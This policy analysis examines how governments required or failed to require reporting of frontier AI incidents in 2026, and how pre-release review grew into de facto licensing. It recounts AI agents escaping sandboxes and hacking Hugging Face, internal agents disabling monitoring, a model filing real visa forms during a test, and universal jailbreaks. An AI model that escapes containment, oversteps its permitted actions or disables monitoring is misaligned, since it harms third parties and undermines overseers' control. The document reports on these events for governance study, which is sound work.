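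In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a framework from ARI that would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. ARI's August plan for such a disclosure requirement would cover companies that train models using more than 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. It is based on American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and report major events in between.

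Each company would tell the government every quarter how much of its computing power it devotes to autonomous research and what share of the results a human examines. It would also report whether its staff can still check the work properly, given how much the systems produce and how fast. Estimates that are harder to audit, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaces, would only supplement these figures. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI would penalise companies for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

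ARI's case does not depend on Kokotajlo being right. Researchers disagree about whether automated research will accelerate without limit or stall, and the evidence is in internal systems that companies have reasons to keep private. Regular figures from every laboratory would help settle the question. They would also be among the industry's most valuable secrets, with the same risk of theft as the reports under Biden's order. The figures on human review have a further limit, because a company can more easily count the results its staff examined than show that the staff understood them.

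ARI would also require a company to file within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. If a laboratory handed most of its experiments to AI agents, the government would know within days. Under SB 53, the company would have to mention this change only if it had assessed the change as a source of catastrophic risk, and it could wait until the next quarterly summary to do so.

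## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what counts as reportable

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. It switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure their full ability. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with almost no internet access, but they got out. By OpenAI's account, they inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke into its systems to look. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company.

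Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own. On 16 July it announced the breach and described more than 17,000 automated actions by what appeared to be an AI agent. Days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack, OpenAI connected it to its own test, and on 21 July OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". The day before, it had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped from a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

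California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI over the breach. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were already outside the test environment and misusing other organisations' resources. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

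### Why California required no report

California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach falls outside each for a different reason.

The first kind is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury. The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems, not OpenAI's weights, and nobody was hurt.

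The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53 lists the conduct that can create such a risk, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and a model's evasion of its developer's control. The Hugging Face breach matches both descriptions. It falls short only on scale, because the law also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

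The third kind is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its models in any ordinary sense, but again no one was injured.

The fourth kind requires no harm. It occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception that occurs in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads this exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, but OpenAI designed that test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The exclusion better suits an April 2026 test in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from a sealed environment. Officials could still have decided that breaking through a technical barrier is not deception, or that one contained breach does not show a catastrophic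 risk. Their conclusion is defensible, but under this clause it depends on interpretations like these.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since companies might run fewer sealed tests if they had to report every time researchers provoked bad behaviour to study it. But the exclusion depends on why the test was run, even if its effects spread outside the laboratory. A company could deliberately provoke deception, accidentally let the model reach the internet, and still fall within the exclusion.

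Another OpenAI finding is harder to exclude. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes an early October disclosure that agents OpenAI used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the main remaining question is whether they materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would answer that question first, and any report it made to the Office of Emergency Services would be confidential.

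Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. By September, according to Pho, he was saying the original draft would have been better. SB 1047 would have covered some incidents that injured nobody, so the breach would have had a good chance of qualifying.

### Why OpenAI told the European Union

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published on 18 September. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several kinds of harm. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to health in this incident. Disruption of critical infrastructure also counts if it is both serious and irreversible, but Hugging Face, a website for AI developers,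 is probably not critical infrastructure.

The remaining categories are more arguable. One covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, including the right to protection of personal data. When OpenAI announced the incident, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Another covers serious harm to property or the environment, and whether the incident qualified would depend on the cost of the damage. Under the Act's definition alone, OpenAI might have had a reasonable argument for not reporting the incident.

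The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, greatly weakens that argument. It lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category and sets no minimum number of injuries or amount of damage for them.

OpenAI may have made the notification without accepting that it had a legal duty to, since lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model still in testing. A company unsure of its legal position in Europe loses little by notifying the AI Office, but could be fined if it wrongly stays silent. OpenAI had no such reason to be cautious in California.

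GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident or require developers to routinely share what they learned. The AI Office may therefore know how the models escaped while another laboratory, without knowing this, runs a similar test with the same weakness.

### How the facts came out

GovAI found that the public learned of the year's incidents from independent researchers, AI companies' announcements, the companies that agents had breached, and government testers. Several jurisdictions already required incident reports, but none of these incidents became public through those reports.

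Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to speak publicly about the incident. OpenAI then gave its account and said it was working with Hugging Face on a fuller one. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, carried out an outside investigation. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports.

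GovAI agrees that the voluntary investigations of these incidents produced concrete lessons, but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Outside investigators without legal powers can examine only what a company agrees to show them. If OpenAI had withheld records that METR and Redwood wanted, the two groups could have complained publicly but could not have forced the company to hand them over.

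The events Anthropic disclosed in October were much less dramatic. Hoefer describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic itself told the government what had happened.

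The earliest applications were about five months old when the public heard of them. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. It then told the police fairly quickly, probably within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed if the law had covered the event. Nearly all the delay came before detection, and a deadline that starts at discovery does not cover that period. Such a deadline also puts no pressure on a company to search its records, and a company that searches less will have fewer incidents to report.

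Testing organisations such as METR have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If the monitoring system misses an incident, the company may have nothing to report until an outsider complains.

### Control incidents and near misses

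The federal government adopted a much wider definition in October. President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and promptly repair any damage. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. A day later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published joint guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents.

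As Hoefer describes it, the guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) An incident can qualify even if it affects no one outside the developer. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, the guidance does not treat the result as a control incident.

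The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent finds a way out of its sandbox, but a technician happens to shut down the test before the agent leaves. The developer has learned that the sandbox does not work, and every other developer that uses a similar one could learn the same.

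The table applies three definitions to the events of 2026. California's entry for Hugging Face comes from state officials, and the other entries are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Event | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | Not reportable | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach | Control incident |
| Real visa forms filed during a test | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |
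| False tip to the police | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably a control incident |
| Internal agents that disabled monitoring | Reportable if deceptive and a sign of greater catastrophic risk | Unclear | Control incident |

The federal guidance has by far the widest coverage, but it is voluntary. The recommended steps for developers are to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. The task force said that companies "must" disclose incidents, but its statement is not a statute, so a company that ignored it would risk the government's displeasure rather than a fixed penalty.

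GovAI had proposed a month earlier that legislators make similar duties binding. Its brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would cover every row of the table. Sufficiently serious events would also require an independent investigation, which would not need the company's permission. The developer would have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that it had fixed it and make sure other developers learned from it.

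GovAI also recommends that regulators specify which data developers must preserve, since an investigator cannot reconstruct an attack from deleted logs. It further recommends requiring developers to make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it. Hugging Face could see that it was under attack, but days passed before OpenAI recognised that its own models were responsible. Easier tracing would help most when the victim notices an attack before the developer does.

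Reporting near misses could produce many reports. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If ten developers reported 80 events each, an agency would have 800 reports to read, and true near misses would add more. The EU's AI Office has about 40 people working on AI safety. An agency could ask for a few lines on most events and a full account of the worst, but at first the developer would decide which were the worst. The legislators who narrowed SB 53 avoided this burden, but the state then received no required report of the year's best-known AI incident.

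### The case that existing law was enough

Opponents of a special reporting duty can point out that the Hugging Face breach became public quickly without one. Hugging Face announced it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general demanded answers. SB 53 would have given OpenAI more than 13 days to file a report.

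Iowa's attorney general led the group, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The group demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant documents and data, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Utah also signed the letter, although its attorney general's office had led the states' objection to Biden's reporting order.

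The attorneys general did not need a new AI law to make these demands. The letter says OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, "including consumer protection and data-privacy statutes" (quoted in City & State PA, 2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

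Bonta filed the lawsuit on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's title page lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance as legal grounds, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state could in principle use it to penalise a breach of another statute, including SB 53. Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public, and the court will have to decide whether that includes an AI company's experiments.

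Some of the allegations closely resemble violations of SB 53's duties. Bonta says OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the more specific claim that the company lacked the continuous monitoring its safety framework called for. A failure of that kind could also violate SB 53.

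The older laws let the state seek remedies that SB 53 doesn't provide. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The civil penalties are small by comparison, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000. The total could be very different if the court instead counted each misleading statement as a violation.

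OpenAI disputes the state's account. Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit supports the opponents' argument in an important respect, because an ordinary investigation produced the most useful figure anyone has on how often a developer loses control of its agents. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI gave the state that number itself, although SB 53 had not required a report of the breach that started the investigation.

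But the investigation began because Hugging Face had noticed the attack. It is a technology company with the skill to detect an intruder, and this intruder took thousands of actions. A small charity or a rural hospital might never have noticed, and then the attorneys general would not have known to ask about it. Bonta's office says OpenAI's agents also attacked informational websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

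The state also complains that the subpoena produced little detail. It says OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of the full set of incidents it knew about. A reporting duty could have specified in advance what OpenAI had to hand over, but it would not necessarily have produced more detail, because a first report under SB 53 can be very short. Lawmakers who want the logs would have to pass a law that requires them.

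Existing criminal law also has a gap here. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, Americans would probably call it cyber-espionage and a violation of the main federal hacking statute. But that statute punishes intentional intrusion, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so the victim of an attack must sometimes tell the public about it even though the developer of the attacking model doesn't have to.

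Nobody can count the incidents that companies never disclosed, which is the biggest problem for the case against mandatory reporting. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others did not mean they had none. Within months, Meta's models were also known to have escaped. The known cases cannot show that voluntary disclosure works, because they include only incidents that someone chose to disclose or an outsider noticed.

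The same problem limits the argument for a reporting duty, because supporters cannot say how many known incidents companies are hiding. A duty also would not reveal incidents that a company has not found. It would be most useful for events like the 80 at OpenAI, which the developer knew about and could have listed.

### Safe harbours

Bonta's complaint gives other companies a reason to be careful about what they admit. It cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, an OpenAI research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise, and the number of incidents OpenAI gave the state. It also quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. A lawyer at a rival laboratory could reasonably advise it to publish less.

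The complaint also alleges that OpenAI hid the true extent of the problem, so silence carries a legal risk too. But silence leads to legal trouble only if someone finds out about the incident, while any plaintiff can use a published admission.

For this reason GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours for companies that report early and candidly. A narrow safe harbour would stop prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. A broader one would reduce the penalty for a company that reported promptly, and the broadest would block some lawsuits.

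The broadest protection would be hard to justify to a victim such as Hugging Face, which might want compensation for the attack. It could also protect a company that kept running dangerous tests and reported each failure on time. The narrow protection avoids most of that problem but may be too weak to change a cautious lawyer's advice, since investigators could still use a report to work out which logs to ask for. A middle course would reduce penalties only for a company that had kept proper logs, reported soon after the event and fixed the fault. Measuring promptness from the event rather than its discovery would also give companies a reason to monitor their models more closely.

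A safe harbour also protects a company only from the government that grants it. If California had promised leniency for an early report, OpenAI would still have faced Alabama's subpoena, demands from 14 other states and questions from the European Commission.

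## Government review before release: China and Washington

Many opponents of reporting worry more about what a government will do with the information than about the paperwork. An official who learns that a company is about to release a powerful model can ask it to wait, and the company may find it hard to refuse. These opponents see mandatory reporting as the first step towards licensing, in which a company needs permission to release a model. China has adopted licensing, and the United States reached something similar in 2026 without first passing a reporting law.

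### From filing to approval in China

China began with an ordinary reporting duty for algorithms that let companies launch a service first and file afterwards. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could sway or mobilise the public has had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing describes the algorithm's type and uses and includes the company's own assessment of it.

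China introduced a stricter procedure for chatbots in interim measures that took effect in August 2023. Generative AI services that could influence public opinion now need a security assessment as well as a filing. A draft published that April required companies to apply for the assessment before offering the service. The final text left out that condition, but in practice the regulator still insists on it. Baidu, the search company, unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, when the first approvals came through.

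A company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which passes the application to Beijing. The company submits its security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Officials then test the model with their own questions.

A technical standard from 2024 sets pass marks for the company's own tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version set these:

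| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused |
| Sensitive questions the model should answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or break up the country. Other groups cover discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers. The last test in the table keeps a developer from passing with a model that refuses every question about Chinese politics or history. The standard also advises developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark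 for these. A Chinese model can therefore complete the process without being tested for the abilities that most concern American and European legislators.

The Financial Times reported in 2024 that the process took one company in Hangzhou months. The company failed the first time without learning exactly why, asked other developers what they had done, adjusted its model and passed the second time. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025. Another 306 applications, built on models that had already passed, had gone through a lighter local procedure.

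Those numbers are evidence that prior approval need not cripple an industry. But a government can also use its approval power for purposes unrelated to safety. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator was holding up AI features that Apple and Alibaba had developed for iPhones in China, and that people familiar with the matter blamed the trade dispute with the United States.

The 2023 measures exempt research and internal use if the company does not offer the service to the Chinese public. New legislation may change this. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Standards that covered the whole life cycle would apply during training, long before the current review begins.

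China's experience shows that officials can turn a filing system into an approval system in under 18 months without writing the change into the law. It is weaker evidence about what would happen elsewhere, because the Chinese state controlled online publishing long before it asked for algorithm filings and would probably have demanded approval of chatbots even without a register.

### The executive order of June 2026

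American officials had for some time been testing models before release, by agreement with the companies. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after release. The agreements did not provide for making the testing public. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

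President Trump set up a more formal process on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to these models for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order says that nothing in the section containing these measures authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

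The government gets its 30 days before a developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", as the law professor J. Benton Heath points out in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*. News reports often described the 30 days instead as a wait before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long these partners may have the model to themselves. A company that followed the order exactly could spend a month with the government and then an indefinite period with a chosen group of customers before anyone else could use the model.

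An earlier draft had set the review period at 90 days, and shortening it did not satisfy everyone who feared licensing. One critic wrote in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* that the order was still building the infrastructure for a licensing regime, and that classifying the details was "egregious". By contrast, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had most of what a workable system would need but should have made it mandatory.

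### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable had more safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to selected organisations. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. This requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

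The two sides' accounts of the danger differ. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials of a way around the safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

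The legal basis was new. Export law normally controls goods, software and technical information that leave the country or reach foreigners. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

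The department soon backed down, so it never had to defend its theory at length. On 26 June it let trusted partners use Mythos again, and more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after a 19-day absence. At the same time, and perhaps in exchange, Anthropic promised to give federal testers its future frontier models before release (Bove (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

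The Commerce letter did not strictly contradict the executive order signed ten days earlier, because the order's disclaimer covers only its own section on frontier models and Commerce was relying on a 2018 statute. But companies had been told that the new review was voluntary, and they now knew the government had another way to take a model off the market.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

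Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies, after previewing it to officials for about a month. OpenAI said that the government had requested the limited release, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company described the arrangement as voluntary. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not that officials would have to approve each customer. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

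The framework promised in the June order was supposed to replace these improvised decisions. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at that day's White House meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

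In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), twenty-eight organisations that rarely agree, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some parts, but objected that the public and smaller laboratories could not see even the standards and structure of a process that might decide who gets to use a model. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.

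### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Later reports list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. The two-page accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from accidentally breaking into systems.

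The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord also does little to inform the government, because the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers Mascellino describes requires the company to send them to officials or publish them.

The Super Intelligence Force separately called in October for immediate disclosure of incidents. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the accord, which had none. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. A company could meet the December date for hiring an auditor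 by signing a contract, since the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### Licensing in practice

Experts from across the political spectrum have called the American arrangement "de facto licensing", according to Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress. His *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. After June, officials had set the standards, approved the early users and decided when the public could have a model. Practising lawyers have noticed the same thing but described it more cautiously. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the framework voluntary "with mandatory implications",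 and Mayer Brown warned that any company selling AI over the cloud could receive a letter like Anthropic's if Commerce extended the same reasoning.

"Licensing" fairly describes what Anthropic and OpenAI experienced in June, but it overstates the law. No rule bars a company from releasing a model without approval, though nobody knows what would happen to a company that declined to take part.

An ordinary licensing system would in some ways have treated American AI developers better. A drug company that applies to the Food and Drug Administration knows what evidence to supply and roughly when to expect an answer, and it can ask for a hearing if the agency refuses. American AI developers have none of these assurances. The government has classified both the tests and the thresholds, though The Next Web points out that the framework is not classified, so officials could publish it without declassifying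 anything. Most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so the people building a model may be unable to learn how the government will judge it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS. Chinese developers are better off in this respect because they can read the pass marks.

Officials have some reason for secrecy. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. Examination boards publish a syllabus but keep their questions secret. The government could likewise say which kinds of ability it measures, how long a review lasts and who makes the decision, without revealing the tests.

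A company also has few ways to challenge a government decision it thinks is mistaken. The June order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. The export control statute exempts decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies. That leaves narrower arguments, such as the claim by Anthropic's customer that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Such a case can take months or years, whereas Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks by negotiating.

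### What voluntary testing can find

Britain has tried to learn about models before release without deciding whether companies may release them. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with developers. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

The institute has found things that a company's own report might have missed or softened. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in every system it tested. It also found that safeguards were improving, as a jailbreak for biological misuse took its testers about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. In hacking, the best models could complete about half of the tasks it rated apprentice level, compared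 with about a tenth in early 2024.

The institute also tested Fable before its release. Anthropic says that the British institute, the American government and others spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards and had not found a universal jailbreak. Such results can help a developer fix weaknesses before criminals find them, and they give ministers something to rely on besides the developer's word.

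The institute cannot make a company hand over a model, its weights or its training records, and it cannot demand more time or delay a release. Google confirmed to Time in 2025 that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and the institute could not penalise Google for this. Because the institute depends on the companies' goodwill for its next test, it also has a reason to be tactful in what it publishes. The 2025 report gives trends across models without naming the systems behind most of its results, so readers cannot tell which company had the weakest safeguards.

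That weakness is also why companies can cooperate with the British institute without much fear. A developer that shows it a dangerous flaw risks an awkward conversation, whereas in Washington the same flaw could lead to an order like the one Anthropic received. The American government had helped test Fable before the launch, but Anthropic still received the order three days afterward. Other companies may reasonably conclude that testing with the government gives them little protection.

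### Did reporting lead to control?

Opponents of mandatory reporting can claim that events in 2026 proved them right. The James Madison Institute, a free-market research organisation in Florida, had warned that a regulatory choke point, however well designed, would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian-leaning research organisation, made a similar complaint days after the Commerce letter, in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). He thought the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic", and worried about what might happen to companies out of political favour. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

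The GPT-5.6 release is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI told officials about the model a month in advance, and they used that time to ask for a restricted launch. If OpenAI had said nothing, officials would have had less opportunity to ask. A legal duty to notify the government would give officials the same opportunity with every frontier model.

The Anthropic case fits the argument less well. As far as the public record shows, Commerce acted on a warning from another company about a model that was already on sale. The order did not result from a report by Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have prevented it by keeping quiet. Commerce used a power from a 2018 export law, which would have existed even if no one had proposed AI reporting.

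Voluntary sharing, the alternative that many opponents of mandatory reporting prefer, can also lead to government control over who gets a model. The James Madison Institute wanted companies to keep sharing models with CAISI voluntarily a few weeks before release, because this would require "no new legislation and no novel legal authority". OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6, sharing its plans although no statute required it to, and officials still ended up approving its customers.

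Supporters of reporting draw the opposite lesson, that informal control grew because Congress had not defined what the government could ask for or what it could do with the answers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have had only private, one-off orders available. Several senators told the administration in *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a rigorous and predictable review "requires a statutory framework". Anthropic objected to the order against it but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law.

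California and the European Union give this argument some support. California has received confidential reports since January 2026, but the law gives it no power to block a model's release, and it had to sue when it wanted to change OpenAI's conduct. The European Commission can order a recall, but it must let the company see the Commission's file and respond to its findings. Neither government has turned its reporting duty into an approval requirement, though one year in California and a few months of enforcement in Europe are limited evidence.

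The supporters' argument also has a gap. A statute that only required reports would have left the export law unchanged, so it would not have stopped the Commerce Department from sending its letter. It might have given the department better information to act on. Conner's proposal deals with this by asking Congress to require disclosure and judicial review whenever an administration restricts a model under any law, and to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models. Some bills in Congress already include similar emergency powers. For a company worried about licensing, the limits on those powers would matter much more than the length of the reporting form.

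## New York, Illinois and Congress: state laws or one national rule

New York and Illinois have enacted laws that closely follow California's SB 53, and a bill in Congress would override all three. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban and adopted much of California's wording.

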